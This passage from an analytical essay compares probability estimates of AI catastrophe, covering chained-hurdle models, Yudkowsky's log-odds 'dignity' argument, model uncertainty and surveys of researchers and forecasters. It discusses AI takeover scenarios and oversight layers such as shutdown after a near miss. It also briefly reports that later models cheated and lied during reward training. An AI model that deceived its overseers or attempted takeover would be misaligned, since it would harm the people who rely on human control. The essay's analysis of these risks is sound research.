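Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. The long period matters most for oversight, because they expect small risks to accumulate and danger to recur whenever AI gains an ability that existing safeguards don't cover. This is close to Yampolskiy's argument about endless exposure.

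Cappelen and colleagues intended the table as a problem for strong optimists, but it is at least as awkward for anyone nearly certain of catastrophe. Their pessimist gives each of the four layers only a 10 per cent chance of working and still ends up with a one-in-three chance of survival. To reach a 95 per cent risk, each layer could have only about a 1.3 per cent chance. Many pessimists would say that their figure assumes somebody builds superintelligence, which removes the two plateaus and leaves alignment and oversight. Each of those two could then have about a 2.5 per cent chance of working for the same 95 per cent risk. The limit would be 0.25 per cent each for Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent risk, and 0.005 per cent each for Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. A single layer with a 10 per cent chance of working keeps the risk at or below 90 per cent, whatever the other numbers are.

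Here, though, correlation helps the pessimists, because the layers may fail together. Suppose each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of working on average, but that chance is 80 per cent in the half of possible worlds that are competent and 20 per cent in the other half. The risk that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or 21 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if the layers were independent. The shared effect of competence therefore makes survival more likely in Soares's list and less likely in this one. In both cases it moves the answer away from the extreme that simple multiplication gives, so both sides have to account for it in both arguments.

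### A hopeful chain with a pessimist's numbers

A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, who calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, put the risk of AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent. He considered five ways this could be avoided and estimated the chance of each working if the others haven't. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training is enough to align them, and a 70 per cent chance that better methods succeed if it isn't. Together, these leave a risk of 8 per cent (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). He then gave a 60 per cent chance that a frightening near miss would lead people to shut the dangerous AI down, and a 20 per cent chance that even a superintelligence couldn't kill or disempower everyone.

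The table puts a pessimist's numbers into the same chain. The numbers are invented, but they are roughly what someone who accepted most of MIRI's arguments might give.

| Way out | Reviewer | Pessimist | Reviewer's risk if only this figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 5% | 8.2% |
| Better methods align them | 70% | 10% | 7.8% |
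| People shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 10% | 5.8% |
| The AI can't defeat everyone | 20% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Overall risk | 2.6% | 72% | |

The disagreement over ordinary training changes the result most, by a factor of 3.2, followed by better methods, by a factor of 3, and then near misses. If the reviewer accepted the pessimist's view of the first two and kept the rest of his own numbers, his estimate of the risk would rise from 2.6 to 25 per cent. Whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether it could win have little effect by comparison, because the two sides nearly agree about them.

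This differs from the comparison of Carlsmith with Soares, where the largest gap was over what happens once unsafe systems are in use. The reviewer is much more hopeful than Carlsmith that the problem won't arise, so the gap between him and a pessimist is larger on that question.

The reviewer's two alignment figures are also where he is most likely to have committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He says each figure is conditional on the earlier hopes having failed, but he gives 70 per cent both times. If ordinary training has failed to align a superintelligence, alignment is probably harder than he thought, so he should be less hopeful about better methods too.

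Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each work 95 per cent of the time. If alignment is hard, ordinary training works 10 per cent of the time and better methods work 25 per cent of the time. Before either is tried, ordinary training has about a 70 per cent chance of working, as the reviewer says, and better methods have a 74 per cent chance. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is easy drops to 11 per cent, and the chance that better methods will work drops to 33 per cent. This correction raises the reviewer's estimate of the overall risk from 2.6 to about 6 per cent. The fallacy could therefore account for a factor of about two, which is worth correcting but far short of 72.

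The pessimist's total, by contrast, falls sharply if he raises his estimate for just one way out. If he keeps every other number but accepts the reviewer's 60 per cent for a near miss that leads people to shut the AI down, his risk falls from 72 to 32 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, he would have to give each of the five ways out only about a 1 per cent chance, including the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence.

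## How much confidence the argument itself deserves

All of these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. The chance that it isn't is called model uncertainty, and it matters most for extreme estimates. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 40 per cent can make several mistakes without being far off, but even a small chance that the argument is wrong could make an estimate of one in a thousand much too low.

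Yudkowsky allows for surprises, but he expects most of them to be bad. He explains why in his April 2022 "death with dignity" post.

### Why Yudkowsky marks plans down

Yudkowsky writes that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems 40 per cent likely to work, its real chance of working is zero. He gives even a plan that looks certain to him perhaps a 50 per cent chance, to allow for unexpected disasters.

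His reason is that mistakes seldom help. Nearly everything in a rocket has to work, so an error will almost always make the flight worse. If engineers misunderstand something basic about rocketry, the rocket is likely to explode even earlier than they feared, rather than reach its target on half the fuel. He thinks the same is true of a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Much of this is common experience. Planners count the obstacles they can see and, in a new field, miss many others. Fermi's reactor worked the first time, but his team had measurements that made success look much more likely than 40 per cent.

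The same rule should apply to an AI's plans, though. An AI's attempt to take over the world would also be complicated and untested, and it might fail for reasons the AI hadn't foreseen. Pessimists can answer that a superintelligence would foresee more than people do and could wait until it was almost sure to win. That answer is convincing for a system far beyond human ability, but less so for the first system able to make a serious attempt.

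Readers can also easily count the same risk twice. Yudkowsky already guesses that about half of the problems will stay hidden until late. Someone who has lowered their estimate of the chance of safe AI for that reason shouldn't lower it again on the grounds that untested plans tend to go wrong.

### Measuring progress in log odds

Yudkowsky measures progress in log odds rather than percentage points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.1 per cent means odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

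Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The odds of survival go from 1:999 to 1:499, which is almost exactly a doubling, so the project has added one bit. Raising the chance from 50 to 67 per cent also adds one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1.

| Bits added to a 0.1% chance | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3% |
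| 7 | 11% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 13 | 89% |

These figures lie on an S-shaped curve that Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. He thinks humanity is on the flat part at the bottom, where even a very good project barely changes the percentage. People who look only at the percentage may give up or talk themselves into believing in a bad plan. If they instead compare how much two projects would raise the log odds of success, a gain he calls "dignity", they can choose the better one without pretending that either will probably save the world.

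His harsh discount is also fairly consistent when measured in log odds. If "certain to work" means 99 per cent, cutting it to 50 per cent divides the odds by 99. The same division leaves a 40 per cent plan with a chance of about 0.7 per cent, close to the zero he gives it.

But a bit adds much more to the chance of survival when that chance is near 50 per cent than when it is near zero. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds one chance in 1,000 of saving everyone, while going from 50 to 67 per cent adds one in six. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, because effort mattered more then, and that he partly burned himself out.

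### Which parts were a joke

According to the MIRI colleague whose account Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, only the title and the closing exchange were jokes, and Yudkowsky meant the rest of the post seriously, including the advice about log odds. The title announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. In the closing exchange, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!"

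A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) accepts the aim of raising the log odds but argues that the slogan is demoralising. Its alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as though one of them will turn up. Commenters objected that card players know what is in the deck, but nobody knows what could save humanity.

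Yudkowsky had warned against a similar mistake. People tell themselves that they are doomed unless some convenient thing is true, so they may as well assume it, and then they do the same with the next unpleasant fact. If they make three such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, their plan applies in less than 1 per cent of possible worlds.

He hopes to be wrong. He writes that if people survive, it will probably be because his picture of the problem is wrong in some unexpected and helpful way, and that they should be ready to take advantage of it. His estimate therefore depends on how likely such an error is.

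### What doubt does to a very low estimate

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of an argument that gives a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If the argument turned out to be wrong, they would put the chance at 30 per cent. Their overall estimate should be:

- from the argument being right: 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.09%
- from the argument being wrong: 0.10 × 30% = 3%
- in total: about 3.1%

That is 31 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Similarly, most of the chance of survival with correlated hurdles came from the possibility that the world is competent.

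This person's estimate stays near 0.1 per cent only if their doubt about the argument is under about a third of 1 per cent, because doubt at that level adds 0.1 per cent (0.0033 × 30%) and doubles the total. They would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of the whole argument, including its assumptions about training, warning shots and how governments will respond. If the argument has five essential steps and each is independently 98 per cent certain, the whole is only 90 per cent certain.

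Pessimists can reply that a mistake in the argument would not necessarily make survival more likely. A rocket may still explode even if an engineer is wrong about the cause. If Yudkowsky is wrong about how training produces bad goals, training might still produce them in some other way. The person in the example would then have no good reason for the 30 per cent, and allowing for doubt would matter much less.

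| How sure of the argument | Total if the fallback is 30% | Total if the fallback is 5% | Total if the fallback is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 2.6% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| 99% | 0.40% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| 99.7% | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The reply is a good one, but correcting an error in the argument could lower an estimate of 0.1 per cent by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and could raise it by much more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that the error is nine times as likely to be an overlooked danger as an overlooked way to succeed. Suppose also that the chance of success is zero in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or 0.39 per cent. This is nearly four times the original estimate, even though most errors are assumed to be overlooked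 dangers.

Doubt about the argument weakens Soares's figure much less than the more extreme ones. If the chance of success is 30 per cent when the argument is wrong, someone who is 84 per cent sure of the argument gets Soares's 5 per cent chance of success. They would have to be nearly 99 per cent sure to get Yudkowsky's one in 200. To get Yampolskiy's one in 10,000, they could put the chance that his argument is wrong at only about one in 3,000, even if the argument itself gives no chance of success.

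Yudkowsky and Soares also think there is a limit to how confident anyone should be of the danger. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they correct Hinton for saying that Yudkowsky is 99.999 per cent confident, which they write "would constitute an insane degree of confidence."

### Karnofsky's case for a wider range

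Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, set a much lower limit. In August 2022 he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who thought that, if developers built transformative AI very soon, the odds of an AI takeover would be under 10 per cent or over 90. A 90 per cent chance of takeover leaves a 10 per cent chance of success. With the 0.1 and 30 per cent figures used above, someone who gives success that chance is only about two-thirds sure of the pessimists' argument.

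He answered Yudkowsky's post more directly in *Success without dignity*, where he gave people more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought that "luck could be enough" should be the starting assumption, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and those who think it nearly certain have to show why. Soares starts from the opposite assumption because he thinks people would survive in only a narrow range of outcomes. This difference explains much of the disagreement over the fallback figure.

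Karnofsky describes how luck might be enough. An AI that has learned from human writing might need only a modest amount of reward training to do what its supervisors want. Learning to fool the supervisors could be too difficult to be worthwhile for an AI of roughly human ability. Trustworthy AIs would then outnumber dangerous ones and could help with alignment research, security and monitoring.

He discusses three main objections:

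- AI systems might become far more capable than people before anyone has an aligned system of roughly human ability.
- Systems might need ambitious goals of their own to reach human-level ability at all.
- A few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them.

He finds all three plausible but thinks each is less than 50 per cent likely. If they were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, there would still be a 12.5 per cent chance that none was. This roughly fits his figure, although he doesn't calculate it that way and his story could fail in other ways.

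Karnofsky also thinks most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close. A mosquito net with large holes may still prevent malaria. The point is a useful reply to long lists of what companies and governments are doing badly, because such lists don't show how much competence survival requires. But Karnofsky's examples are all successes, and in each case people could recover from mistakes.

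Part of his case has also weakened. When he wrote, the most capable models had received very little reward training. He considered this a good sign but expected it to change. Later models received more, and some of them cheated and lied, though better training then helped. This is a reason to lower his estimate somewhat but not to abandon it.

Ten and 90 per cent are round numbers, and the rules of probability allow estimates beyond them. Karnofsky said he could imagine being about 70 per cent confident in Soares's view that AI is dangerous by default if he had thought about it much more. He doubted that most people were in a position to be that confident, or that they should trust Soares or Yudkowsky enough to be certain.

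### Hinton's two figures

People can also allow for error by considering what others think. In 2024 Hinton said he personally put the existential risk at more than 50 per cent. He said he doesn't usually give that figure because "there are other people who think it's less", and that taking their opinions into account brings it to 10 to 20 per cent. The higher figure is his inside estimate, based on his own reasoning, and the lower is his all-things-considered estimate.

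If Anyone Builds It quotes Hinton's higher figure, correctly describing it as personal, but omits the lower one. News reports usually give the lower figure and omit the higher. In 2025 TechSpot quoted Hinton as saying there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would take over, "but that's just a wild guess". A reader who saw only one figure could easily think he was much more or less worried than he is.

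Hinton didn't explain how he combined the opinions, but one simple method is to average the log odds. If he says 50 per cent and someone whose opinion he trusts as much as his own says 5, the result is 19 per cent. A pessimist at 99.5 per cent who averaged with the same person would get 76 per cent. The pessimist would still be very worried, but would now put the chance of survival at nearly one in four instead of one in 200.

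It is hard to decide whose opinion to count and how heavily. Yudkowsky scorns the idea that people must mix his view with everyone else's. Independent thinkers would certainly be less useful if they only reported averages, and others might then average those averages and count the same opinions several times. It makes sense for Yudkowsky to publish the estimate he reaches from his own reasoning, so that others can assess that reasoning. But someone deciding what to do still needs an estimate that takes everything into account, including other people's views. Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent is most fairly compared with Hinton's own figure of over 50 per cent, not the 10 to 20 per cent that Hinton reaches after listening to other people.

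### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole exercise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- Induction uses similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, but AI has never caused human extinction, and past inventions or animal extinctions are too different to give a rate.
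- Deduction uses a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size. There is no such theory of how people might lose control of AI.
- Subjective judgement relies on the forecaster's skill, normally shown by a record of good forecasts on similar questions.

They argue that nobody can have the right kind of track record for forecasting AI extinction. They compare a forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability with another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would come out ahead. Someone could therefore greatly exaggerate very small risks for a whole career without anybody being able to tell from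 the scores.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell a 1 per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk. The problem is different for someone who gives survival only a 0.1 per cent chance. If a forecaster gave that figure to 100 events that really had a 3 per cent chance each, about three would happen. If 0.1 per cent were right, the chance of two or more happening would be about 0.5 per cent. Overconfidence of this kind would show up quickly, but nobody has a hundred comparable events to test it on.

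Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base costly policies on such probability estimates, because they can't justify doing so to the people who would bear the costs. One reply is that leaving AI alone is also a decision, and it depends on a judgement about how large the risk is, even if nobody writes down a percentage. The uncertainty also gives no reason to assume that the risk is small.

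Yudkowsky and Soares also have doubts about these numbers, but for a different reason. They complain that people in Silicon Valley casually swap P(doom) figures. They would rather give several probabilities, each for a different response from society, because a single high figure can make a preventable disaster sound inevitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the 90 and 30 per cent in the earlier calculation are guesses. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. But even with inaccurate inputs, the calculation shows that near-certainty is hard to justify. Anyone who thinks nobody can measure these chances has good reason to distrust Karnofsky's 10 per cent, and even more reason to distrust one in 10,000.

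### Who chooses to study the question

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who give these estimates are unusually worried to begin with. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world. Those who think it might destroy the world are more likely to go into AI safety, where a high P(doom) can become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting attracts worried people too.

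Suppose 100 people read the arguments, and ten conclude that the risk of disaster is over 50 per cent while the other 90 put it at 5 per cent. Half of the worried readers take up AI safety, but three of the others do. Five of the eight people in the field then think disaster is more likely than not, although 90 of the 100 readers disagreed. If newcomers defer to the field, the imbalance will grow.

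Selection can affect the arguments as well. People who expect a disaster spend more time looking for ways it could happen, so the list of dangers may grow faster than the list of reasons for hope, whatever the true risk is.

Selection also affects the other side. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody is less likely to work for a company trying to build it, and the company's employees have financial reasons to think it will go well. People who study a danger for years may also be worried because of what they have learned. Yudkowsky's history doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection, since he set out to build superhuman AI quickly and only later became afraid of it.

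Selection into the field makes agreement among AI safety researchers weaker evidence, which is a good reason not to judge the argument by how many of them accept it. But it doesn't show what is wrong with any particular argument. A pessimist who already ignores other people's opinions can accept this point without changing their view, but still has to explain why so many informed people outside MIRI are less certain.

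### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) asks how much weight others should give Yudkowsky's confidence. He argues that Yudkowsky has a mixed record at best on new technology and tends to be too sure of dramatic claims.

Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions did not come true. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet by 2010 at the latest and thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

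Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite its own code. The AI would need little computing power, and the world would change little until the AI suddenly took over. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of data and computing power, and it is already affecting the economy though no one has built a superintelligence. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts, which now looks like a dead end.

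Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also says it may be unfair to bring up what someone wrote at 20, although he thinks the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the present one about AI. He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high.

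An AI safety researcher objected in the comments that a mixed track record is unavoidable for people breaking new ground. Cautious people can keep a clean record by making no large claims. Yudkowsky recognised AI risk long before most researchers did, and many of them later moved towards his views. The commenter suggested correcting for his overconfidence but still taking his ideas very seriously.

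Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from giving accurate probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99. The difference does matter for many decisions. If AI is 99.9 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction makes a lasting difference in only one world in 1,000, compared with 95 in 100 if the risk is 5 per cent. Garfinkel later said he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

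Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one public forecast, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records the terms of their wager, which required the AI to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits.

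In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives OpenAI's account that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. By these accounts, an event that Christiano had thought very unlikely happened. Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano did.

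Yudkowsky gave the result about twice the chance the other man did, which is one bit of evidence for his view. Someone who had equally trusted the two men's views of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, or slightly more. But his 16 per cent was only a minimum, so we can't tell from the record whether he expected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve.

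The wager was about how quickly AI would improve, and Yudkowsky could be right about that and still be wrong about whether people can align it. Even if the whole bit counted towards his view of alignment, it would be small compared with the gap between the two sides, since going from a 10 per cent chance of survival to 0.1 per cent takes nearly seven bits. His older mistakes don't refute his present argument, but they make it hard to believe that his chance of being wrong about an untested technology is less than one in 300.

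## How the estimates compare with those of other experts and forecasters

Researchers have collected several thousand estimates from other people, which offer a check on confidence like Yudkowsky's. Outside MIRI, no large group has given a typical answer anywhere near 95 per cent, even among people who work on AI safety full-time. The surveys have serious flaws, though, and are better evidence of how widely people disagree than of who is right.

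### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, runs the largest survey. In late 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 (roughly one in seven) replied. It worded the question about extinction in several ways and gave each version to only some respondents.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) later used one version as the model for a survey at Harvard. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median of their 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. A second version, which covered only the next 100 years, had the same median but a mean of 14.4 per cent. Journalists quote both means, often without saying that they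 come from different questions.

A third version mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and its median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this figure should have been lower than the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers keep several wordings because answers in earlier surveys depended on the wording. Wording mattered even more for questions about progress. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

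Some researchers also objected to the survey as a whole. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high, and AI researchers are even further from the pessimists than those figures suggest.

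The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave high answers, but few respondents can have been nearly certain. Half the respondents to the first version answered 5 per cent or more. If 15 per cent of all respondents had answered at least 95 per cent, the mean would have been about 16 per cent even if everyone else had given the lowest answer consistent with the median. The true share must be smaller, since many people gave answers between these extremes.

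Most AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, however. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

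### People who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk give higher probabilities of extinction than researchers who publish at AI conferences. They have usually thought about extinction more than those researchers, who may not have considered it much.

The five MIRI answers that ran from 66 to 98 per cent come from one such survey, Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, contacted about 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind or three other groups, or had recently left OpenAI, and got 44 replies. He asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent, and the means were about 30 and 40.

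On the second question, the MIRI respondents averaged 80 per cent and those from OpenAI about 21. Respondents who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28, so MIRI is unusual even among organisations that study the same problem. Its answers account for only part of the worry in the survey, since leaving them out lowers the overall mean only from 40 to about 35.

The comments show that some people's estimates depended on how they read the question. One respondent who answered 50 per cent said 15 would be closer on a narrower reading. Another answered 96 but would have said 85 if a disaster caused by developers' indifference did not count as "unintended". A third put the risk at 2 per cent, although they thought people had about a 94 per cent chance of achieving AGI.

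Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a disaster caused by unsolved safety problems. On the survey question closest to his prediction, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 per cent) did. He thought the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim.

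*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reported lower figures than Bensinger's from a similar population. It was sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent. The survey's definition included deliberate misuse, so other things being equal, its figures should have been higher than Bensinger's.

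However, only one of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Clarke and colleagues also had people choose from a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look more normal. Bensinger's respondents could write any number, but they may have known that he was worried himself. With a few dozen people in each survey, these differences could explain why the results differ by a factor of two or three, even if neither survey is wrong.

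Both surveys took place before ChatGPT was released. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk work estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and the highest was 95. Nine people, or 15 per cent, answered 70 or more. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war, so the figures for AI alone would be somewhat lower.

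The organisers had invited people because of their work on such risks, and critics complained that most came from a small circle of like-minded organisations. A survey of MIRI's allies would presumably have given a higher median. Even so, these specialists were probably about as worried as any group that could be surveyed outside MIRI, and most of them thought people would probably keep control of their future this century.

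| Group | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI did not do what its deployers wanted | 30% | 40% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | 5% | 16% |
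| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

### Forecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, usually over a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various global disasters and debated them for months. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two of the superforecasters' median estimates, a 0.38 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century and a 2.1 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The AI specialists' medians were about 3 and 12 per cent respectively.

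The individual answers were much further apart. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of participants put the chance of extinction between less than one in a million and 37 per cent. Only about one person in 20 gave a figure above 37 per cent, even though the tournament included specialists in AI risk.

The Irish Times also cites a much higher estimate from a group of nine forecasters, who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. Their forecast covers an extra century, but that alone can hardly explain the gap. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She adds that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless".

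Low forecasts of the danger from AI this century are also open to doubt because forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve may underestimate the danger too. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected in 2021. But that mistake, like Yudkowsky and Christiano's wager on the same contest, concerned how fast AI would improve rather than how dangerous it would be.

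In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to separate these two issues with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario for progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

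| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom-right figure is the most useful comparison with Soares's estimate. It is conditional on something close to AGI arriving by 2030, which removes most of the disagreement about timing, and it includes disasters much smaller than extinction. The median expert still puts the risk at 10 per cent, while Soares puts the risk of extinction at 95 per cent or more if current trends continue. AI that matches the best humans is not yet superintelligence, but Soares thinks one would soon lead to the other, and the forecast runs for 70 years after 2030.

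The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35. A general belief that AI is harmless therefore can't explain the low extinction estimates that superforecasters gave in 2022. They seem to think a disaster would be very far from ending humanity, much as Carlsmith did when he and Soares disagreed about what would follow a trillion dollars of damage.

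### How far people move when they talk

Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to argue and could earn money for persuasive explanations, but their views hardly converged. This suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's reasons was not the main cause of their disagreement.

FRI then tried a more focused version with 22 people. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions about the next few years whose answers ought to change their minds. Neither side moved far towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, have closed the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

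The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or large falls in population or well-being within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. So the sceptics thought AI might eventually do enormous harm, but that this was very unlikely this century.

A much shorter discussion had a clearer effect on a less expert audience. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the idea that AI trained on human writing might be easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. People filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly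 180 who attended.

The main question came from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did chose a higher range.

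| How much people already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The results warrant considerable caution. Soares both gave the lecture and co-wrote the study. The audience chose to attend an evening lecture based on a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt they should agree with the speaker afterwards. The experts rated their own expertise, and their average answer fell because two of the ten changed their answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and call the evidence about experts weak.

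Still, it is hard to think of conditions more favourable to a high estimate. The audience was already worried, heard the case from one of its authors, and answered a question that assumed nobody would intervene. Even so, half of the people gave an answer in the 60–80 per cent range or lower. The talk apparently convinced some newcomers that the danger was real, but an hour's discussion did not persuade most of them to take the several further steps needed to reach Soares's own figure.

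### Estimates from late 2026

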